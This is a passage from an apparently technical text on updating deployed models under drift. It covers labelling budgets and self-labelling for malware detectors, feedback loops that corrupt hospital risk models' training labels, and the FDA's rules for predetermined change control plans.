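Labels from analysts avoid the poisoned user reports that spam filters receive. But the owner of a malware detector can pay analysts to label only a limited number of new programs, called the label budget, and must decide how to use it.

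### Choosing which programs to label

The simplest rule is to have an analyst label the programs whose classification is least certain. If three new programs have malware scores of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.90, the analyst labels the one at 0.48. But a hundred near-copies of one program may all score about 0.48, and labelling them all improves the detector little more than labelling one.

Another rule, CoreSet, chooses a varied set of programs to label by repeatedly picking the one farthest from all those already labelled or chosen. Suppose each program is a single number, the owner has a label for 1, and 2, 6 and 10 are new. CoreSet picks 10 first, then 6. This avoids near-copies but tends to pick programs that resemble nothing else.

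BADGE combines the two aims by favouring programs that the detector is uncertain about and that differ from one another. It multiplies each program's features by the gap between its score and the detector's verdict. A program that scores 0.48 gets a benign verdict (0) and a multiplier of 0.48, while one that scores 0.90 gets a malicious verdict (1) and a multiplier of 0.10. This shrinks the features of programs with confident verdicts towards zero, so they end up close together. BADGE then picks programs whose multiplied features are far apart.

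Minnei and colleagues compared these rules on 1.5 million Windows programs in monthly batches and on Android apps in quarterly ones. They used test-then-train evaluation and, after each batch, retrained the detector on every labelled program so far. These are the F1 scores of a random forest, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of benign programs:

| Programs labelled in each batch | Android, 1% budget | Android, 10% budget | Windows, 1% budget | Windows, 10% budget |
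|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never updated) | 78.1% | 78.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Random choice | 78.0% | 81.4% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| Most uncertain | 76.3% | 83.6% | 67.6% | 89.6% |
| Most varied (CoreSet) | 76.0% | 81.8% | 64.8% | 82.1% |
| Uncertain and varied (BADGE) | 80.1% | 84.4% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| All (no budget limit) | 86.1% | 86.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

With a 10% labelling budget, BADGE came within 2 points of labelling everything. With a 1% budget, choosing programs only for uncertainty or only for variety did worse than choosing at random, and on Android it did worse than not updating the detector at all. Training on a few unusual programs can make the detector worse.

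Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers tested three formulas for uncertainty, which all rank programs in the same order when there are two classes. Yet their scores differed by up to about 2 points on Android, which must come from ties and randomness in training.

The 10% budget also requires a lot of labelling. The Windows data contain roughly 60,000 programs a month, so the analysts would label 6,000 a month, which takes 75 working days.

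### Training on the detector's own verdicts

Self-labelling adds training data without manual labelling. The detector's owner sets two thresholds, such as 0.95 and 0.05, and adds programs that score above the first as malicious and programs that score below the second as benign. The owner leaves out programs that score in between.

The detector can be confident and wrong. Suppose a detector works by counting, like the spam filter, and one permission appears in 50 of 1,000 benign apps and 5 of 1,000 malicious ones. Then a new family of 200 malicious apps arrives, all requesting that permission.

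| Labels for the new family | Benign apps with the permission | Malicious apps with the permission | What the permission indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | Benign, 10 to 1 |
| The detector labels all 200 as benign | 250 of 1,200 | 5 of 1,000 | Benign, 42 to 1 |
| An analyst labels 50 as malicious | 50 of 1,000 | 55 of 1,050 | About even |

Self-labelling makes the detector four times as confident in its mistake, and the detector will rate the next variant of the family as even safer. After an update with the analyst's 50 labels, it no longer treats the permission as evidence for or against malware.

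Minnei and colleagues tested self-labelling in 24 combinations of data, detector, threshold rule and number of self-labelled programs, and it did worse than never updating in all of them. On the Windows programs, F1 was 66.3% without updates, 60.3% when the detector labelled the 10% of programs it was surest about, and 56.1% when it labelled 80%. A second rule used separate thresholds for the two classes so that the self-labelled programs would include enough of the rarer malware, but it did no better on Windows.

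Self-labelling did help when the detector first retrained on an analyst's labels and then labelled some of the remaining programs itself. This beat using the analyst's labels alone when the analyst's budget was 1% on Android and 2% on Windows. The best results came from self-labelling only 10% or 20% of each batch, and the benefit shrank as the analyst's budget grew. Minnei and colleagues picked the best mixture for each data set after seeing the results, so an owner who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

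The strongest evidence for retraining a detector on its own labels comes from a detector of harmful prompts rather than malware. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, found that retraining this way every week cut missed cases from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which they attribute to slow drift.

That explanation fits the malware results. Self-labelling works if the detector is still right about nearly all new cases when it labels them. The frozen detectors on LAMDA were missing about half of all malware within three years, and self-labelling would add those missed programs to the training data as benign.

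### Fifty labels a month

CITADEL combines analysts' labels with a more careful kind of self-labelling. It makes two copies of each unlabelled app and randomly flips 1% of the features in one and 5% in the other. If the detector classifies the first copy with at least 95% confidence, CITADEL trains it on the second copy with that prediction as the label. The flips imitate the functions an app gains or loses in new versions, so the detector learns not to depend on any single feature.

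CITADEL chooses apps for the analyst by adding three measures: a small gap between the two class probabilities, low confidence in the verdict, and distance from the nearest labelled app. With two classes, the gap is always twice the confidence minus 1. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give a confidence of 0.7 and a gap of 0.4. The first two measures are therefore identical after CITADEL rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so the sum counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

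Haque, Kamol and colleagues labelled 40% of the first year's apps and then added a fixed number of labels each month. The F1 scores are averages over the test months:

| Labels a month | Analyst's working days a month | APIGraph (apps from 2012–2018) | LAMDA (apps from 2013–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never updated) | 0 | 67.2% | 30.9% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 90.1% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 91.9% | 73.8% |
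| 200 | 2.5 | 92.6% | 75.4% |
| 400 | 5 | 93.5% | 77.7% |

The first 50 labels a month added 40 points on LAMDA, and the next 350 added 7. Fifty labels a month comes to fewer than 6,000 over the whole test. Adding more labels from the first year helped far less than adding recent ones. A detector that had labels for 90% of that year's apps and no later updates reached only 33.1%.

The choice of apps to label also mattered. With 400 randomly chosen labels a month, the F1 on LAMDA was 36.1%, compared with 75.7% when the analyst labelled the apps with the smallest gap. This difference is much bigger than the one Minnei and colleagues found, perhaps partly because CITADEL also trains on its own verdicts, which could outweigh randomly chosen labels.

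CITADEL's lead over other methods is less certain. At 400 labels a month on LAMDA, four of the six methods compared with it flagged more than 80% of benign apps as malware, so they had probably failed to adapt properly. MORSE, the better of the other two, reached 64.5%. CITADEL still missed 24% of the malware and flagged 2.3% of benign apps.

For each unlabelled program, SEED finds the most similar labelled one and trains the detector to give both the same answer, which avoids explicit self-labelling. This can still spread a mistake, because the match may belong to the other class, but SEED skips programs that have no close match.

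The researchers compared SEED with a 2023 method by Chen, Ding and Wagner, which trains the detector to group related malware together. All the methods below received 100 new labels a month. The scores, averaged over months, measure how well a detector ranks new malware above benign programs. A perfect score is 1, and the scores are not comparable with F1.

| Data | SEED, 20% of early labels | 2023 method, 20% of early labels | 2023 method, all early labels |
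|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.810 | 0.613 | 0.795 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.879 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.958 |

SEED did much better than the 2023 method on two of the three data sets when both had few early labels. Amalapuram and colleagues attribute the exception, APIGraph, to its features, which group similar system functions and so suit a method that relies on related programs looking alike. SEED gained little from more labels each month. On the Windows data, it scored 0.793 with 50 labels a month and 0.777 with 200, a difference well within the variation between runs.

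SEED sends the analyst the programs closest to the labelled ones, which worked better than sending the farthest. When Amalapuram and colleagues tried the farthest programs, most were benign, and the detector became biased towards that class. In CITADEL's tests, however, choosing the farthest apps worked well, reaching 75.3% on LAMDA without the other measures. The two systems define distance differently, which may explain the conflict. CITADEL measures the distance to the nearest labelled app, while SEED averages the distance to all stored programs of a class. A program from a small, well-known family can have a large average distance and still be nearly identical to a labelled program.

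### Malware that slips back through

An update can also make the detector miss malware it used to catch. Ghiani and colleagues measured these errors, called negative flips, with a small neural network on two collections of Android apps, ELSA (75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019) and TESSERACT (about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018). They trained the network further on each new quarter's apps, all of them labelled.

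To reduce flips, they added Yan and colleagues' focal distillation penalty, which makes the new version imitate the old one. They weighted the penalty 1.5 times as heavily on apps that the old version classified correctly, a much smaller increase than the one used for images.

| Data | Training at each update | Malware newly missed, apps so far | Malware caught, apps so far | Malware caught, current and later apps |
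|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Latest quarter only | 3.2% | 84.0% | 79.3% |
| ELSA | Latest quarter, with penalty | 1.1% | 83.7% | 78.5% |
| ELSA | All quarters so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| TESSERACT | Latest quarter only | 2.9% | 84.9% | 70.8% |
| TESSERACT | Latest quarter, with penalty | 1.8% | 81.3% | 61.9% |
| TESSERACT | All quarters so far | 0.5% | 92.3% | 71.1% |

For every 1,000 malicious apps tested, an ordinary update on ELSA therefore let through about 32 that the previous version had caught, which is nearly 4% of the malware caught before. The rates are averages over all updates, whether they raised or lowered overall detection. A linear classifier did worse, at 6.1%.

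Methods designed to prevent forgetting didn't solve the problem. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier data, had a flip rate of 3.4% on ELSA. Replay with 200 stored apps reduced the flip rate only to 2.8%, although larger stores reduced it further.

On ELSA, the penalty removed two-thirds of the flips and reduced false alarms, while the share of malware caught fell by less than a point. On TESSERACT, it reduced the flip rate by about 1 point per update, but the share of current and later malware caught fell by 9 points. In a deeper network that reads an app's sequence of instructions, it cut the flip rate from 7.1% to 3.4%, but the share of malware caught fell from 76.3% to 63.9%.

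A likely reason is that the penalty also applies, at a lower weight, to apps that the old version got wrong. When the old version misses a new kind of malware, the new version partly learns to miss it too. Training on all quarters so far avoids this and had the highest detection rates on both collections, but the owner has to keep every labelled app.

Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how much old malware returns. Antivirus products also use signatures, which catch known files even when the classifier misses them, so negative flips matter mainly for altered copies. Ghiani and colleagues argue that a few Android families keep producing such copies for years. In LAMDA, however, only 10 of the 1,380 families appear in every year up to 2024. Where most families disappear quickly, catching more new malware matters more than avoiding negative flips on old malware.

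## Hospital risk models that change their own data

A hospital risk model can change the outcome it predicts, unlike a malware detector, whose verdict doesn't affect whether a program is malicious. The model estimates a patient's chance of an event such as death or kidney failure, and it becomes a classifier when the hospital sets a threshold above which staff should act. If they act and the patient recovers, the hospital's records will describe someone who looked dangerously ill but had no event, and the next update will use that record as an ordinary labelled example.

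Hospitals still have reasons to update their models. *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reported the often-quoted figure that performance decayed over time in 91% of 128 pairs of model and data set. The pairs combined four standard kinds of model with 32 data sets, and only some of the data came from healthcare. The 91% counts every pair that got worse, however slightly. Models that share a data set also tend to decay together, so the 128 pairs are weaker evidence than 128 independent results would be. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* points out that there is less research on updating in medicine than in industry.

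### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 adults admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital within two weeks, using 91 items such as laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers trained the model on records from 2010 to 2018, then ran it on records from 2019 and 2020 as if it were in use.

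Correct labels can arrive late in hospitals. *Validation is not enough*, which follows four clinical systems in use, reports delays of hours to days for acute care and weeks for diagnoses and imaging. Subasri and colleagues therefore built a detector that needs no labels. It compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, and tests whether the two sets differ. They tried it on changes they already knew about:

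| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Moving a model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Different sex | No |
| A more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| A change in how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) one hospital ran | Yes |
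| The COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, during the first wave | Yes |

A change in how often doctors ordered a test reduced model performance, but a better test had no detectable effect. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing.

They then compared three policies: never updating the model, updating it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, and updating it when the detector found a shift. Updating after a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals, though the main text doesn't report by how much. The best settings updated the model every 120 days on the latest 60 days of data. The fixed schedules all updated more often than that, which may partly explain why they did worse. Fixed schedules did better in Dasari's simulation,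 but its triggers were based on the error rate, not the model's outputs.

Triggered updates also outperformed the locked model during the pandemic, with a reported "Delta AUROC" of 0.44. This can't be an absolute increase. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored 0.56 or less, close to guessing, whereas the researchers' model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the reported diagnosis groups. The figure may be a percentage, which would make the gain tiny, so only its direction is reliable. For comparison, half-yearly retraining raised AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, and quarterly retraining did no better.

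Longer training at each update made the Toronto model worse, because it forgot earlier patients and overfitted the recent ones. "Longer" probably means more passes over the same data, since the researchers tuned the number of passes. Updating on only some patients, such as those the model had classified correctly, worked less well than using all of them.

The researchers replayed old records, so no doctor acted on these predictions and the recorded deaths did not depend on the model. Deaths recorded while a model is in use would depend on it.

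### How a correct prediction spoils its own label

Suppose 100 similar patients each have a 40% risk of a serious event. Treatment halves the risk, and the hospital treats anyone whose estimated risk is at least 30%.

1. The model correctly gives these patients a risk of 40% and flags them.
2. Doctors treat all 100, and 20 have the event.
3. The hospital updates the model on these records, and it learns that such patients have a risk of 20%.
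4. The next 100 patients arrive. Their estimated risk is below 30%, so the model doesn't flag them.
5. Doctors don't treat them, and 40 have the event.

After the next update, the model again predicts a 40% risk, so the hospital ends up treating every other group of patients. This results in an average of 30 events per 100 patients, compared with 20 if the model had never been updated.

Keeping all the old records doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model starts with 100 untreated patients, 40 of whom had the event. After the first treated group, the records contain 60 events in 200 patients, or 30%, so doctors also treat the second group. The records then contain 80 events in 300 patients, about 27%, so doctors don't treat the third group. After that, the estimate keeps crossing the threshold, and doctors again treat every other group.

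The update learned a true fact, because 20% is the risk of such patients when doctors treat them. But the decision whether to treat depends on the risk without treatment. The two are related by

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction from treatment)

In the example, the recorded risk is 40% × (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 20%. If doctors treated only 40 of the 100 patients, it would be 40% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 32%, and the updated model would still flag them.

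A hospital risk model causes concept drift when its predictions lead to treatment that prevents the predicted events, and test-then-train evaluation gives a misleading picture of this drift. Suppose a model correctly predicts 40 events without treatment, and treatment prevents half of them. The hospital records 20, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If treatment prevented nine events in ten, the hospital would record only 4, and the same correct model would appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model seems to degrade. They argue that refitting may not always be the best response.

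*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes how a risk score becomes one of the causes of the outcome once it prompts interventions. A new score fitted to the resulting records is accurate only while the old score keeps prompting those interventions, but the hospital removes the old score when it installs the new one.

Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, general practitioners could already see version 3 scores, and might have been acting on them, when the developers were building version 4. One safeguard is to keep computing the old score and flag a patient if either version does. In the worked example, the old 40% would still trigger treatment. The drawback is that the old version's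 false alarms remain.

### When a false alarm comes true

A wrong prediction can also produce the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. When many such patients die, the retrained model predicts an even lower chance of survival for patients like them.

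In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop with the records of 31,269 intensive care stays at one hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the program changed the record from survival to death, as if the patient had received only palliative care.

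The model initially gave false alarms for 20% of survivors. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die in any case, the model would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 survivors. If doctors trusted it completely, the hospital would record 280 deaths, of which the model caused 180. If the model had also flagged 70 of the 100 unavoidable deaths, the share of deaths it appeared to catch would rise from 70% to 250/280, or 89%. A hospital should therefore be suspicious of a model that improves sharply after launch, and Adam and colleagues propose a statistical test for such a rise.

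One study compared three versions of a random forest. The first was trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. It did worse than a version updated yearly with the true labels, but better than one updated yearly with the altered labels.

AUROC can fail to detect this kind of damage. In a test with logistic regression, it stayed stable while the false alarm rate kept climbing. AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by estimated risk, and that ranking stayed roughly the same as the estimates rose.

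Updates that adapt quickly to drift did worst. Taking a single gradient step on only the latest records raised false alarms the most, and refitting on only the past year's records was also among the worst. False alarms rose least when the update used all the records so far, including the original training set. They also rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model less often.

### Error amplification

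Two years later, the same team named the self-fulfilling loop "error amplification". *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a model getting worse when it is updated on data that its own errors have corrupted. The definition excludes the worked example above, because there a correct prediction changed the label.

They again used intensive care records and assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. The model predicted death within 48 hours, and they updated it once a year. Three choices made a difference:

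- **Threshold.** Choosing the threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% gave better performance in the long run.
- **Size of the model.** With false alarms at 20%, a logistic regression declined much less than a neural network with four hidden layers, which had enough parameters to fit the false labels.
- **Old data.** When each update included all earlier records, the number of updates made no significant difference. When it used only a sliding window, frequent updates did more harm.

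Automatic methods for finding the false labels mostly failed. One tests how each new record affects the model, much like the Reject On Negative Impact defence for spam filters. On a set of credit records, neither this method nor two others did better than chance, probably because the false labels match the model's existing mistakes.

A cheap correction worked better. It assumes that the records overstate the risk in a known way:

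recorded risk = true risk + false alarm rate × (1 − true risk)

If the true risk is 10% and the false alarm rate is 20%, the recorded risk is 10% + 20% × 90% = 28%, which matches the 280 deaths above. Training fits the 28% to the records, while the model's own estimate stays at 10%. The model's owner needs to know the false alarm rate and how often doctors follow the model, and both can change after launch.

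### Retraining after successful treatment

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from about 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate the feedback loop in which treatment prevents the event a model predicted. For deaths after admission to intensive care, they divided the records into ten periods, retrained the model after each, and deleted a chosen share of the deaths it had correctly predicted.

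Even when only 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, retraining the model once lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model doesn't flag, fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

These losses are surprisingly large, and prevented deaths may not explain all of them. The simulation also assumed that neglect killed 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model flags 90 of them, and preventing 5% of those deaths removes 4 or 5 from the records. It correctly clears about 396 survivors, and neglect adds 4 deaths among them. The two changes are about the same size, and deaths among patients who looked safe are especially misleading as training data.

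One model can also distort another's labels. Kidney failure can lead to death, so a model that prevents kidney failure also prevents some deaths. In records with 1,074 deaths, Vaid and colleagues found that preventing 5% of the kidney failure cases a model predicted removed 18 deaths, and preventing 50% removed 185. The specificity of a new model for predicting death fell from 63% to 58% at the 5% rate and to 54% at the 50% rate. So a hospital could have this problem even with a model it is deploying for the first time.

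### Photographs labelled by a model

The experiments in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) show that labels can degrade in this way outside hospitals too. The paper's hypothetical example is an image-tagging program whose users post automatically tagged photographs online, where its developer later collects them as training data. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and the developer retrains the model on all the examples collected so far.

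Suppose 300 photographs show healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and people have labelled 200 of them as nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely class labels the next 300 such photographs as nurses, which raises the share of nurses in the combined data from 67% to 83%. A model that labelled a random two-thirds as nurses would keep the share at 67%.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the damage:

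total added bias ≤ *δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

If a single round of training adds at most *δ* of bias, the total can't exceed 2*δ* when people label half of the new examples, or 5*δ* when they label a fifth. In experiments, a classifier for small photographs with uneven classes stayed stable, as the limit predicted, but gender bias grew significantly when the task was to label what people in pictures were doing.

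A hospital can't repair its data by relabelling old examples, as the owner of an image classifier can, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

### A hundred alerts on real wards

Adam's and Vaid's studies used real patient records but simulated the doctors, treatments and changed outcomes. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) observed part of the feedback loop in real care. They studied CHARTwatch, which since October 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate.

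A clinician survey and chart review covered 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Roughly one alert in ten led to action that prevented deterioration. With only 100 alerts, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and deciding whether an alert prevented deterioration is a judgement.

The researchers then simulated retraining with rates like these. Each retraining changed the area under the ROC curve by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss at half the rate of prevention. If treatment in the worked example prevented a tenth of the events instead of half, the recorded risk would be 36% and the model would go on flagging the patients.

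### Recording what doctors did

The most obvious remedy is to record which patients received treatment because of the model. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that saves every prediction with its inputs and the time, then adds the outcome later. A hospital would also need to record whether anyone acted on the prediction.

The update could then leave out the affected patients, but how it does so matters. Suppose the hospital has the 100 untreated patients from the start of the worked example, 40 of whom had events, and the 100 treated ones, 20 of whom did.

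| Records used for the update | Events | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 patients | 60 | 30% |
| Without the flagged patients who had no event | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Without any flagged patients | 40 of 100 | 40% |

Colacci and colleagues tested the rule in the second row and found that it may reduce the problem. In the example it overcorrects, because it removes the 80 patients without events and keeps the 20 with them. The rule in the third row gives the right answer, and it did best in both of Adam's studies. But it effectively freezes the model for high-risk patients, so the model can't adapt if their untreated risk changes.

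Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose doctors had followed the model, and also tried adding an input that marked those patients. Neither method fully restored the specificity of the model that predicted deaths in intensive care.

A hospital could instead keep all the patients in the data and correct for the treatment. If a trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, the recorded 20% risk implies an untreated risk of 20%/(1 − 0.5) = 40%. Lenert and colleagues recommend building interventions into the model in some way like this. This is difficult because the benefit varies between patients and doctors tend to treat the sickest. If treated patients therefore do worse than untreated ones, the model may learn that the treatment is harmful.

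Recording also takes up clinicians' time, and the records may not show whether the model influenced treatment, because a doctor who treated a flagged patient might have done so without the alert. Adam and colleagues explained in 2022 that to measure this influence, a hospital would have to record the doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears. They think this is feasible only for a small random sample of patients.

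### Leaving some patients without alerts

Withholding the alert for randomly chosen patients would show what happens without the model. The number of extra events is easy to calculate if doctors would not have treated these patients on their own judgement. In the worked example, withholding alerts from 100 patients would lead to 40 events instead of 20, and the estimated risk would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With only ten patients, there would be two extra events on average, but the standard error would be about 15 points, too large to tell a risk of 40% from one of 20%.

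A hospital can defend withholding alerts from a random group of patients while nobody knows whether the alerts help, which is the usual justification for a randomised trial. Once there is good evidence that they help, withholding them would harm patients for the sake of cleaner data. If doctors treat many of these patients anyway, fewer are harmed, but the group no longer shows the risk without treatment.

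Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that hospitals would not accept random decisions, because doctors would stop trusting a model that gave different answers for two similar patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a randomised trial usually takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date.

A gentler option is to run the model silently before launch, hiding its predictions from doctors. Corbin and colleagues did this with twelve models. The model can't influence the outcomes, and no patient loses an alert that the hospital was already giving. But these records still become outdated, and a silent trial can't detect error amplification, which begins only when doctors see the predictions.

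### Recalibrating instead of retraining

Recalibration is a much smaller update that corrects the level of the estimated risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. In its simplest form, it multiplies every patient's odds by the same number *c*:

new odds = *c* × old odds

With *c* = 1.5, a risk of 10% becomes 14% and a risk of 40% becomes 50%. The owner needs far fewer new labels to fit this one number than to fit the more than 200,000 in the Toronto model. The patients stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If *c* is above 1 and the threshold stays the same, every patient the old model would flag is still flagged, so the only negative flips are new false alarms.

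Recalibration doesn't stop the feedback loop, though. Suppose the hospital has the 100 flagged patients with a 40% risk and another 100 with a 10% risk, whom doctors don't treat. The model predicts 50 events, but the hospital records 30, of which 20 are among the flagged patients and 10 among the others. Recalibration roughly halves all the odds to bring the predicted total down to 30.

| Patients | Risk without treatment | Estimate before | Estimate after |
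|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and treated | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Not flagged | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The high-risk patients fall below the 30% threshold and lose their treatment, as they did after the full update. The estimate for the low-risk patients, which was correct, is now half of what it should be. Recalibration with a second number, which stretches or compresses the differences between patients, could match the recorded 20% and 10% exactly, but the high-risk patients would still lose their treatment.

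The hospital could fit *c* using only patients below the threshold, whose outcomes the alerts didn't affect. In this example the model predicted 10 events among them and 10 occurred, so *c* is 1 and the predictions correctly stay the same. But the hospital has to assume that the same correction suits high-risk patients. If a new infection made only the sickest patients worse, this recalibration wouldn't correct for it.

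## Rules for updating medical devices

A company that sells a hospital risk model in the United States may need the government's permission to update it, even if the update only recalibrates the estimates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. It reviews one version before sale, and an update creates a version it hasn't reviewed. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that the system is designed for devices that stay largely unchanged in use. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

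A locked device gives the same answer to the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version, while an adaptive device keeps learning from new cases during use. A locked device can become outdated through drift, but an adaptive one could produce a new version every day, which is far more versions than the FDA could review.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its device, listing the updates it intends to make and how it will make and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical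 Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and six examples in the new version as in the 2024 one.

### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA wants only a few changes, all specific enough to test. They can include better accuracy from retraining, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), and use in a particular group of patients that the device's approved use already covers.

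The second part, the modification protocol, covers four things for every change:

1. Data: how the manufacturer will collect new cases, decide their correct labels and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases.
2. Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers an update, such as a date, a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
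3. Evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record the result and not release the update.
4. Release: how the update reaches users, how they learn what changed, how the manufacturer will monitor the device, and whether it can go back to the previous version.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

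The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and an update passes if it loses no more than 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass when compared with the previous version, but the device would then detect only 82.5% of cases. The second update would fail when compared with the original, because it would detect only 87%.

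### One permitted change and one that needs review

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes that set off the alarm, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

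The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model's sensitivity is exactly 90% and the margin is 2 points. The retrained model detects 89.5% of the episodes in the test. If the test has 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%, which includes values below 88%, so the update fails. With 4,000 episodes, the interval runs from about 88.5% to 90.5%, and the update passes. If false alarms have also fallen, the manufacturer can release the update, revise the labelling, inform users and file the results in its own records.

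This test doesn't limit negative flips. The new version detects 3,580 of the 4,000 episodes and the original detects 3,600, but the new version could miss 200 that the original detected and still pass. The FDA comes closest to checking for this when it asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model, and whether they plan to report clinically meaningful differences.

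In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's approved uses, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions of a future state.

The other examples follow the same pattern:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
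|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis | Two more smartphones that meet the minimum camera specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining with a different way of deciding the correct answer |
| Feeding tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
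| Shoulder ultrasound | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better accuracy in some of the children it already covers |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan covered the change, but the manufacturer couldn't use the promised reference standard, the method for deciding which answer is correct. A pass mark means little if the labels are produced by a different method.

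Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could then have it seized.

Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has been updated under a plan, the maker of the new device has to compare it with the version from before the updates. The updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

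### Automatic and local updates

The FDA doesn't forbid automatic updates, in which software makes the change without a person reviewing it. It will consider them case by case, based on the device's benefits and risks, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates. For the intensive care monitor, a limit might be a maximum change in the alarm threshold. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model freely.

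The manufacturer must also state whether an update will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients. If updates differ, it must explain which local conditions justify the difference, and the labelling should describe the version each site has.

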